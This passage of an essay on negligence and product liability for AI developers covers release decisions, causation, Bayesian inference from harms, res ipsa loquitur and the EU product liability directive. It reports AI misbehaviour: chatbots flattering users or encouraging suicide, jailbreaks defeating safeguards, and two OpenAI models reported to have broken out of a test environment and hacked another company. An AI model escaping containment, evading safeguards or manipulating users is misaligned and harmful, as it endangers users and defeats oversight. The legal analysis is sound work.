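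Abungu, writing about agents that injure people while working with little or no human oversight, proposes a broad description of the foreseeable harm at the duty stage and a narrower one afterwards. Judges would accept as foreseeable that such agents may hurt people through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Jurors would then decide from the particular facts whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. This division is sensible because a description broad enough to cover almost any accident is harmless if it only lets the case go ahead, but would make developers liable for nearly everything if jurors used it to decide the case.

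Abungu's reason for favouring plaintiffs is more debatable. Abungu argues that developers should bear the risk of surprises because they choose to make their models opaque. They could build simpler systems, such as decision trees, whose workings people can follow, but they prefer more accurate systems that nobody fully understands. But no decision tree can hold a conversation or write a working program, so a developer that wants to offer a chatbot has no transparent alternative and can only choose whether to offer one at all. Abungu's argument is more convincing about autonomy, because a developer can decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval.

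Some harms remain unforeseeable even when described broadly. Choi thinks developers have a stronger defence when others have retrained a model and it then behaves very differently from the original. But Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable for policy reasons, because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. A ruling that a harm was unforeseeable therefore does not always mean that the developer could not have foreseen it.

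### The decision to release

If a developer has taken every precaution anyone can name and the model is still dangerous, releasing it may itself be careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can deal with such a release. As Ramakrishnan reports his argument, courts ask whether a defendant carried out an activity carefully, but seldom whether the defendant should have done it at all. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route endangers more pedestrians than one who drives straight to the shop, but no court will call the detour negligent if the driving was careful. Likewise, Weil argues that if a model does harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

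Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have taken the precaution of not releasing the model, and that courts have used this reasoning before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground, the British judge Lord Reid remarked that if cricket cannot be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The club won that case because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. Ramakrishnan adds that society tolerates the risks of scenic drives but does not similarly tolerate the release of an AI system with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour.

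Hand's formula applies to releasing a model as well as to testing it. Suppose that opening a model to everyone is worth $500 million to its users and developer, but carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a biological disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer should not open the model to everyone. Restricting it to vetted laboratories would give up $200 million of the benefit but remove nine-tenths of the risk, or $900 million of expected harm. The restricted release would still be worth $300 million, with only $100 million of expected harm. A careful developer would therefore release the model only to the laboratories. A developer that opened it to everyone could not excuse a disaster by showing that its filters were the best available.

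Holding a model back prevents less harm once other companies offer equally capable ones, because someone who wants to misuse it can go elsewhere. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can attack computer systems, even openly releasing another may often do more good than harm, because defenders can use it too. Anthropic used similar reasoning to play down the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can check such a claim only by trying the same task on the other models.

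Judges may also be reluctant to second-guess a decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that they sometimes dismiss claims of this type because they doubt their competence or prefer to leave the matter to legislators. For instance, American courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have driving licences.

### A skipped test that would have found nothing

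Suppose a developer promises to run 10,000 test conversations before release but runs none, to save time. The model has a flaw that appears once in ten million conversations, and months later the flaw causes a death. The developer broke its promise, and it was also negligent if any careful company would have run the test. But the test had only a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the flaw, so the death would almost certainly have happened anyway. A plaintiff who must show that skipping the test caused the death should therefore lose.

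If the flaw had appeared once in 5,000 conversations, the test would have found it about 86% of the time. But finding it would not have prevented the death unless the developer also fixed it. Suppose there was a 70% chance that management would have acted on the result, and an 80% chance that the fix would have worked. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three would have happened is only 48%, so the victim would narrowly fail to prove that skipping the test caused the death.

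Weil regards this requirement as a serious weakness of negligence law for AI, because nobody can trace a missing test through a model's inner workings to an injury. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would leave a whole class of deserving victims without a remedy. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages.

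This leniency makes sense when the developer's own carelessness has destroyed the evidence of how often the flaw appeared, because the developer is then to blame for the uncertainty. It makes less sense when the developer has kept the model, because experts can run the skipped test many times and see how often it finds the flaw. A developer that can show the test would have found nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000 has a good defense on causation, though it has no good answer to the charge that it broke its promise.

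Either rule can give developers the wrong incentive. Suppose developers skip ten tests, each with a 30% chance of preventing a death, and ten people die. About three of them would have lived if the tests had been run. Under the ordinary rule, no family can show more than a 30% chance that the test would have prevented the death, so the developers pay nothing and have little financial reason to run such tests. Under a lenient rule, they may pay for all ten deaths. If they paid 30% of the damages in each case, the total would on average match the harm caused by skipping the tests. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

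### Whether the standard is too vague

All of these judgements depend on the word "reasonable", and critics doubt that it is clear enough to support them. Choi supports negligence liability because it focuses on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, while many other approaches focus only on the technology. But Choi thinks the standard works best where people agree on what proper conduct is. Software engineers have argued for years about what counts as reasonable development, and there is little evidence that any one method is safer. The standard may be easier to apply to AI, because there are few leading developers and they use similar techniques.

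As an alternative, Choi suggests the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only when they depart from an established practice in their profession. Where experts disagree, a doctor may follow a minority school even if most colleagues think it wrong. This standard would spare juries from choosing between rival theories of AI safety, and it would make experts testify about the industry's customs. It would also give up much of what Hand established in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a handful of companies competing to release models quickly would largely set the standard for judging their own haste. Choi's safeguard is that no custom could excuse the most plainly unacceptable practices.

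Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who wrote about automated cars, feared that courts would get stuck in costly disputes over obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks this fear is exaggerated, because courts can examine a company's policies, release decisions and overall accident rates without explaining what happened inside the model, just as they can judge a driver careless without understanding the driver's brain. This approach suits a court that can order a company to hand over its figures, but it helps customers and journalists much less because they can seldom compare developers' failure rates.

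Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that the duty of reasonable care covers almost everything a developer does. It applies if thieves steal a poorly guarded model, if a model escapes from a company that never sold it, or if a developer gives a dangerous model to an untrustworthy partner. Negligence also lets a court judge the developer's conduct as a whole. For example, the number of human reviewers a company needs depends on how well its automated monitors pick out suspicious conversations, so it makes little sense to judge either alone. And because a careful developer may escape liability, it has a reason to prevent even a disaster whose damages would far exceed what it could pay.

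A less vague rule would also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" capabilities would require courts to say which capabilities those are. A court would have to weigh risks against benefits, much as it does in a negligence case, to draw a line between the ability to find flaws in simple code, which is presumably acceptable, and the ability to attack a power grid without human help, which presumably is not.

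Identifying specific bad practices could remove some of the vagueness. Cybersecurity bodies have begun listing the worst practices in their field, and Choi proposes a similar list for AI. It might include releasing a model without trying any published jailbreaks on it, or ignoring a test result that the company had defined as a reason to stop. No list could settle whether the developer in the hospital example should have waited two weeks, because the answer depends on a probability, and competent engineers' estimates of it could differ by a factor of ten.

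## How much a harmful outcome proves by itself

After a model does harm, outsiders usually know what happened long before they know which tests the developer ran. The harm itself is some evidence of carelessness, and its strength depends on how much more often careless developers cause that kind of harm than careful ones do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of developers are careless. In a given year, a careless developer has a 30% chance of causing a serious harm and a careful one has a 10% chance, since some failures get past any amount of testing. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the harm is if the developer was careless than if it was careful, so here it is 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest in odds:

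odds of carelessness after the harm = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds that the developer was careless start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. One serious harm triples the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The developer is now much more suspect, but it was still probably careful. In a group of 100 developers, six of the 20 careless ones would cause a serious harm that year, and so would eight of the 80 careful ones.

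Even if the careless developers had all taken care, two of them would still have had a serious failure. Carelessness therefore caused only four of the 14 harms, or 29%, and the other ten were unavoidable.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. If only 5% of developers are careless, the same harm raises the probability that this developer was careless to 14%, and if half of them are, it raises it to 75%. Two people who agree about a failure may therefore disagree about the developer because they started with different estimates of how common carelessness is.

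How strongly a harmful outcome suggests carelessness depends on how much more likely a careless developer was to cause it than a careful one. If a careful developer had just a 10% chance of causing the harm, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the developer is 90% likely to have been careless, when the harm may have been nearly as improbable for a careless developer. If extra care lowers the chance of a public failure only from 10% to 8%, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and a failure raises a 20% prior probability of carelessness to about 24%.

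### Failures that point to carelessness

The ratio varies greatly between kinds of failure. The figures in this table are again invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance that the developer was careless.

| Failure | Chance if careless | Chance if careful | Likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes malicious software for anyone who asks | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 83% |
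| A jailbreak published a year before release still works | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| Experts beat the safeguards with a new attack after days of work | 50% | 45% | 1.1 | 22% |

The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the order of the rows, though not the exact numbers. Better-defended models refuse plain harmful requests, but determined expert teams got past the safeguards of every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025.

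The middle row is the least certain, because common techniques defeated all four chatbots in the Government Accountability Office's test. The ratio could still be 8 or more if all four companies were careless, but it is much lower if all four were careful, because that would mean careful developers often fail in this way.

A vague description of a failure omits most of this information. For example, "A chatbot helped a criminal" fits every row of the table. Outsiders learn more if they can find out how many attempts the user made, whether the technique was already public, and whether the user was trying to get around the safeguards. They can sometimes do this without the developer's help, such as when a victim's family finds the conversation on a phone.

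### Counting incidents

A single harm is usually weak evidence of negligence, but a developer with millions of users will have many smaller incidents, and outsiders can count them. Suppose a careful developer averages four incidents a year and a careless one averages eight. If the incidents are independent of one another, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* incidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!, where λ is the yearly average.

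A careful developer will sometimes have more incidents in a year than a careless one. If outsiders blame every developer with nine or more incidents, they will blame about 2% of careful developers and about 41% of careless ones. Among 100 developers, 20 of them careless, they would blame about ten, two of them wrongly, and miss 12 careless ones. If they lower the threshold to six incidents, they will catch 81% of careless developers but also blame 21% of careful ones, which in the same group means blaming 16 careless developers and 17 careful ones.

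More data improves this trade-off. With three times the exposure (such as three years or three times as many conversations), the averages rise to 12 and 24, so outsiders can set the threshold at 20.

| Exposure | Rule | Careful developers wrongly blamed | Careless developers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Condemn at 6 or more | 21% | 81% |
| One year | Condemn at 9 or more | 2% | 41% |
| Three years | Condemn at 20 or more | 2% | 82% |

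The test improves over three years because the gap between the averages triples while the random variation grows only by the square root of three, or about 1.7 times. But by then a careless developer will have caused about 24 incidents and will probably have replaced the model several times. Catastrophes are also too rare for this test. If a careful developer causes one every 50 years and a careless developer causes one every 25, no outsider will ever collect enough of them to tell the difference.

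Outsiders can calculate the likelihood ratio for the exact number of incidents, k, instead of using a threshold. In the one-year example the ratio is 2ᵏ × e⁻⁴, so each extra incident doubles it. Four incidents give a ratio of 0.29 and lower the probability of carelessness from 20% to 7%. Six leave it almost unchanged, at 23%, and nine raise it to 70%.

### Unequal usage and unequal reporting

All of these figures assume that the developers' models get the same amount of use. If a careful developer's model gets three times as much use as the others, it will average 12 incidents a year, and a rule that treats nine or more as proof of carelessness will give the wrong verdict in 84% of years. If a careless developer's model gets a third of the usual use, it will average fewer than three incidents a year and reach nine only about once in 500 years. A raw count may therefore reflect little more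 than how much a model is used.

Dividing incidents by conversations would fix that problem, if developers published the number of conversations. But a million conversations with office workers about spreadsheets carry different risks from a million with lonely teenagers. A developer that serves the teenagers could take more care than its rivals and still have a higher rate of incidents.

Differences in reporting may distort the comparison even more. A careful developer probably monitors its model more closely and admits more of what it finds. If it reports all four of its incidents while the careless developer notices only half of its eight, both report four a year and the count doesn't distinguish them. If the careless developer notices only a quarter, it reports two and looks safer than the careful one.

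Incidents also come in clusters, as when someone publishes a jailbreak and dozens of people use it in the same week. Suppose a careful developer still averages four incidents a year, but they arrive in batches of four. If the threshold for blame is still nine incidents, the chance of blaming the careful developer rises from 2% to 8%, and the chance of catching a careless one falls from 41% to 32%. Lawsuits can cluster too, as the 30 over Tumbler Ridge did.

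Heavy use also changes what a single incident proves. Imagine that five developers, one of them careless, each handle ten million conversations a year with people in a mental health crisis. A careful developer's model encourages suicide in two of these conversations on average, and the careless developer's model does so in 20. In a typical year, 20 of the 28 cases involve the careless developer's model. A court that knows only that its case is one of the 28 should put the probability that the developer was careless at 71%.

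If a customer hears only that a developer has had at least one such case, the probability that the developer was careless rises just from 20% to 22%, because even a careful developer has an 86% chance of having one. If the customer then learns that the developer had exactly two cases in its ten million conversations, that is overwhelming evidence that it was careful, since a careless developer would almost never have so few. Whether a terrible conversation counts for or against the developer therefore depends on how many others there were.

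### When an accident is enough for a court

Courts inferred carelessness from outcomes long before anyone expressed the argument in odds. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show what had gone wrong inside, but he won because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses when people handle them carefully. Under this rule, called res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from the kind of accident alone.

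American courts use two versions of res ipsa loquitur, the rule that allows negligence to be inferred from the accident itself. Under the older version, as Ramakrishnan describes it, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant had "exclusive control" of the thing that injured her. This requirement helps identify who was careless, since a warehouse owner can hardly blame a stranger for a barrel that only its own staff could reach. The requirement is harder to apply once a product has left the factory. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand after the company had delivered it. The California Supreme Court still allowed the inference, because the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged the bottle after delivery.

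The newer version drops the requirement of control and requires instead that the accident be of a type "that ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of people in the defendant's position. Ramakrishnan thinks this version suits AI better, and the likelihood ratio explains why. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers controls it completely, whether the developer was careful or careless, so proof of control barely changes the odds that it was careless. A developer has no control over a model that people have downloaded, but may still have been careless in releasing it.

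Under the newer version, the question is roughly whether negligence causes most accidents of this kind. A court can easily mistake this for the easier question of whether such accidents are rare when people are careful. Suppose a certain failure has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening with care and a two-in-ten-million chance without it. The failure is extremely rare among careful developers, but the likelihood ratio is only 2. If 20% of developers are careless, the accident raises the probability that this developer was careless to one third, which is too low to infer negligence. The ratio would have to be more than 4 to raise that probability above one half.

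### A malfunction rule for AI models

Ramakrishnan proposes a version of res ipsa loquitur for AI. Under this rule, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would not need other evidence that the developer was careless. Product liability law in many American states already has a similar rule, which lets a plaintiff use a product's obvious malfunction as evidence that it was defective, even if she can't say what the defect was.

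The proposal is meant to reduce victims' costs and uncertainty. Ramakrishnan expects that if a chatbot encouraged a child to die, the family could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, and the company and Google agreed to settle it and four similar cases in January 2026. But the cost of finding the evidence lowers the settlement a family can expect and may stop some families from suing.

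Even a plaintiff who obtains the right documents may find no expert willing to explain them to a jury. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the developers or used to, and some who have left may still own shares. Independent testers depend on the developers for access to the models, which gives them a reason not to testify against the developers.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which a court could use separately or together. The first, borrowed from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs, covers a model that behaves much as a person might and does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. The second covers a model that violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or by third parties. A model that hacks into a stranger's bank account would meet both definitions. A medical chatbot that confidently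 states a dose ten times too high might meet only the second, because an honest mistake by a person is usually not a crime.

The rule could also have a weaker or a stronger effect in court. A plaintiff normally has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the developer careless, or the judge will end the case. She then has to persuade the jury that the developer was probably careless. Under the weaker version, a permissive inference, the malfunction is enough to meet the first requirement. The jury may then find for her on the malfunction alone, but it does not have to. Under the stronger version, a reversed burden of proof, the jury must find for her unless the developer shows that it was probably careful.

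The permissive inference and the reversed burden differ a great deal when evidence is missing, though they would differ little if juries could calculate exact odds, because the side favoured by the odds would win under either rule. Suppose a developer has lost its safety test records, and the jury has no idea whether it ran the tests properly. The developer may still win under the permissive inference, since the plaintiff has to persuade the jury, but it loses under the reversed burden. The reversed burden is therefore harsh on a careful developer with poor records, although it also gives developers a reason to keep good ones.

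Ramakrishnan clearly supports the permissive inference and presents the reversed burden as a more aggressive option. One objection to both is that a plaintiff who can win by proving a malfunction has less reason to uncover and publicise what the company did wrong, so the public learns less. Ramakrishnan replies that it's unfair to make injured people pay for an investigation that benefits everybody else. Plaintiffs also have a financial reason to investigate, because juries award more against a company that behaved outrageously. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its chatbot into one week.

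The other main objection is that a malfunction may be weaker evidence than Ramakrishnan supposes. Ramakrishnan calls it a "powerful evidentiary proxy for negligence" because the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But the behaviour may also have been too rare for any reasonable test to find. In the example with 28 cases, the inference would be right 71% of the time, which is good enough to let a case go to a jury but a poor reason to treat negligence as settled. A developer should be able to cite its failure rate in response, as the developer with two cases in ten million conversations could.

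### Testing the rule on two cases

A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager to kill himself has malfunctioned under both definitions, because in many places it would be a crime for a person to do this, and no parent expects it of a chatbot. The behaviour is also good evidence of carelessness. The danger is well known, a developer can test for it specifically, and Ramakrishnan notes that several developers already monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. If the model did this repeatedly over weeks of conversation, the case against the developer is stronger, because the developer had many chances to catch it through monitoring.

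Even under this rule, the family has to prove that the chatbot's words contributed to the death. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might keep a higher standard for claims that a model merely gave a user facts that he used to harm himself than for claims that it encouraged him. The same facts can be useful to doctors, novelists and worried friends, and a malfunction rule that covered every such answer would push developers to make their models refuse all these questions.

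Suppose a criminal spends a week inventing a new jailbreak, gets a model to write malicious software and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Whether this is a malfunction under the criminal-law definition depends on how the jailbreak worked. A human programmer who knowingly wrote the software for a criminal would be guilty of a serious offence. But many jailbreaks deceive the model, for instance by convincing it that it is helping with an authorised security test, and a programmer who sincerely believed that would probably not be guilty.

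The definition based on expectations is no clearer. The hospital's patients surely expect that a commercial chatbot will not help anyone attack their hospital. But it is hard to argue that they are entitled to expect safeguards no expert can beat, when OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly acknowledged that they can't provide such safeguards.

The inference should fail here because a skilled attacker with a new method is likely to succeed against careful and careless developers alike, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same software would be strong evidence of carelessness if the model had written it at the first request, or after a jailbreak that had been public for a year. A court applying the rule to jailbreaks would therefore have to consider both the output and how the user obtained it. A sensible version would require the plaintiff to show that the user made an ordinary request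 or used a technique that was widely known at the time. The hospital could still sue without the rule, but it would need other evidence of carelessness.

### The European Union's presumptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the EU's product liability rules, makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product causes death, injury or some other kinds of damage. Software, including an AI system that runs on the developer's own servers, counts as a product, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

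A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. To make this easier, the directive sets out several rebuttable presumptions, which a court must accept as true unless the other side disproves them. A court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the directive requires it to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
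- an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The European Parliament and Council give an exploding glass bottle, much like the one in *Escola*, as an example of an obvious malfunction. Once a victim has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

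Another presumption could matter more for AI. If a case's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so this may be a much lower standard. The directive's introductory text mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, as well as having to explain an AI system's inner workings. The victim does not have to explain how the system's features make her case hard to prove, but the developer may dispute that the difficulty exists.

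For the chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, these rules are at least as favourable to the family as Ramakrishnan's. The directive covers death, and foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. A court could well call the encouragement an obvious malfunction. The developer might reply that a chatbot's answer is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That exclusion covers the contents of files such as e-books, and the family would say their complaint is about the AI system that produced the answer. European courts will have to decide whether the exclusion applies to chatbot answers.

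The directive is harder to apply to the attack on the hospital. The presumption for obvious malfunctions probably won't help a victim who relies on foreseeable use, because the directive describes such use as "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour, and a criminal's week of work on a jailbreak hardly fits that description. An injured patient could still argue that the weakness made the model less safe than the public may expect. If she succeeds, the developer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the criminal. The hospital couldn't recover anything for its computers under the directive, because it protects only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a person defrauded by an AI sales agent is no better off under it than under American negligence law.

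### The state-of-the-art defence

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk or state-of-the-art defence. It is narrow because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot escape liability by showing that its own staff, or even the whole industry, did not know of the defect.

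The defence also depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether a reasonable developer would have paid to look for it or could have fixed it. If a flaw appears once in ten million conversations, finding it reliably takes about 30 million test conversations. A court that weighed the cost of those tests against the danger might excuse a developer for not running them. Under the directive's wording, however, the developer would struggle to use the defence, because the technology to run the tests existed. Similarly, a developer that has publicly stated that its safeguards probably have undiscovered weaknesses can perhaps argue that nobody could have found a particular jailbreak, but it can't argue that the general weakness was unknown.

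The defence is even narrower for a model that runs on the developer's servers. The directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the relevant knowledge includes what becomes known during that period. If a researcher publishes a new jailbreak in March and a criminal uses it in June, the developer probably cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the jailbreak when it released the model in January. Manufacturers also remain liable when a product is defective because they did not supply a security update needed to keep it safe. This is reasonable for a fully hosted model, since the developer can install the update itself.

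A careful developer can lose a case under the directive. A European court's order to pay shows only that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that the company could not prove a defence. Customers cannot infer from the order that the company was careless unless the judgment also describes what the company did.

### How the member states have applied it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which each of the 27 member states has to pass by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after December 8. The original text gave December 9, but the EU has corrected it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Models already on sale remain under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a model can bring it under the new ones.

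Many governments were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older law for now.

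National laws will also differ. The directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it lets them exclude the state-of-the-art defence if they already did so under the old rules, or remove it for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), covering developments up to August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law already did.

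Finland and Sweden have also drafted a looser test for when a case is too difficult for the victim to prove in the normal way. The directive does not clearly allow this, and Reed Smith expects courts may have to settle the question. Until they do, the same evidence might be enough for a presumption in Sweden but not in Germany. If Finland passes its draft unchanged, a developer whose model had an undiscoverable flaw could also lose there but win in Germany, despite having taken the same care in both countries.

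## Records that show what the developer knew and did

To judge whether a developer was careful, outsiders need evidence of what it knew and did before the harm. Most of this evidence is inside the company, in test results, internal messages and conversation logs. Some gets out when the company publishes an account of a failure, when employees talk to reporters, or when a victim's family searches his phone. In an American lawsuit, outsiders can get much more through discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

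A record, like the harm itself, is evidence of negligence only if careless developers leave it more often than careful ones do. An engineer's email complaining about a deadline is weak evidence, since almost any company would have one.

### Warnings before release

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

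The update's results in OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call".

Commentators disagreed about how much the testers' unease should have counted. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that models that feel odd are common during development, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before release.

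An outsider choosing between these views would need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers call 30 of the 100 slightly off, including all three harmful ones. An update that testers call slightly off then has a 10% chance of being harmful, compared with 3% for updates overall. A careful developer would ask the testers what felt wrong and test for it, rather than cancel 30 updates to avoid three harmful ones.

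OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its release process, which is stronger evidence against the company than the testers' hunch because OpenAI already knew of the risk. The testers had worried about tone and style without explicitly naming sycophancy. But OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

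OpenAI can partly defend the missing test, since no developer can build a test for every known risk at once, and OpenAI says it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. Whether that excuses the company depends on what its usage data showed by early 2025, which outsiders have not seen.

OpenAI also chose what to include in this account. Its admissions are more believable than its reassurances, because it could easily have left out the testers' unease without outsiders knowing. Its claim that the user trials went well helps the company, and outsiders cannot check it.

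A warning is strongest as evidence when it describes the danger that later caused the harm and reached someone who could act on it. Even then, it can mislead outsiders who don't see the other warnings. Suppose employees send management 200 specific warnings in a year. Management acts on 190, investigates the other ten and sets them aside. A disaster follows that one of those ten had warned about, and a journalist obtains the memo. Read alone, it makes the company look reckless, though the full file would show that management usually acted on warnings.

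### Time and staff for testing

The parents of Adam Raine, who died on April 11, 2025, at 16, base part of their case on how quickly OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its first release in May 2024. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google event, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that, "according to reports", the company squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week.

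The claim about the single week appears to come from a July 2024 Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal also printed. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The story supports the claim but does not say that OpenAI had planned to spend months. The tests it describes were for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so spending more time on them would probably have taught OpenAI little about how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal teenager.

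A member of the OpenAI team that ran the tests told the Post that a week was enough to finish them, though the schedule was "squeezed". The team had begun rehearsing a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". These are the company's own statements, but a court could look for emails about the fallback plan. If the plan existed, it was a real precaution, because it let OpenAI keep its launch date even if the new version failed.

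Adam died 11 months after that launch. OpenAI had plenty of time for further tests in those months, so what it learned and did then matters more than the hurried week. The sycophantic update came out about two weeks after he died, so it played no part in his death.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another plaintiff, repeats the one-week allegation and quotes the same anonymous remark about a launch party that OpenAI planned before the tests. Because the lawsuits repeat the same story, they count as only one piece of evidence for it.

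The Raines also cite general criticism from former employees. William Saunders, an engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, according to the Post. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team and left days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was well placed to know, but he did not identify any test that OpenAI should have run on GPT-4o but didn't.

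Outsiders usually learn how much time and staff a developer devoted to safety work from leaks like these, or from what the developer chooses to publish. Neither figure is strong evidence of care, because a prepared team with automated tests can do more in a week than an unprepared one in a month, and a large team can still miss things. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and researchers at Amazon still got around them. A list of the tests a team planned but did not run would be much better evidence, because an outsider could ask whether any of them would have caught the problem.

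### Test results and the developer's own limits

A developer is in the position of the hypothetical Developer D if it releases a model after its own tests show that the model has crossed a limit the developer set. Outsiders rarely see such test results unless an employee leaks them or a court orders the developer to hand them over.

A limit written in general terms is harder to use as evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the models may have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development. The experts could have been more definite if the policy had set a numerical limit. Without one, the best evidence would be a message in which OpenAI's staff concluded that the models had reached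 that level.

A good result can also mislead if the test was too easy. According to the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions. The test apparently gave the model one prompt at a time. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 73.5% on a newer test that used longer conversations. Some of the drop may be due to harder questions. But Adam sometimes exchanged more than 650 messages with ChatGPT in a day, according to the complaint, so a single-prompt test was a poor guide to how the model would respond to him.

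On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. If its staff knew this before April 2025, OpenAI resembles Developer B, whose staff had warned of the same weakness. If they found out that summer, the family can argue only that the company should have tested long conversations sooner. Internal emails could probably show when they learned it. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

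### Safeguards that were already available

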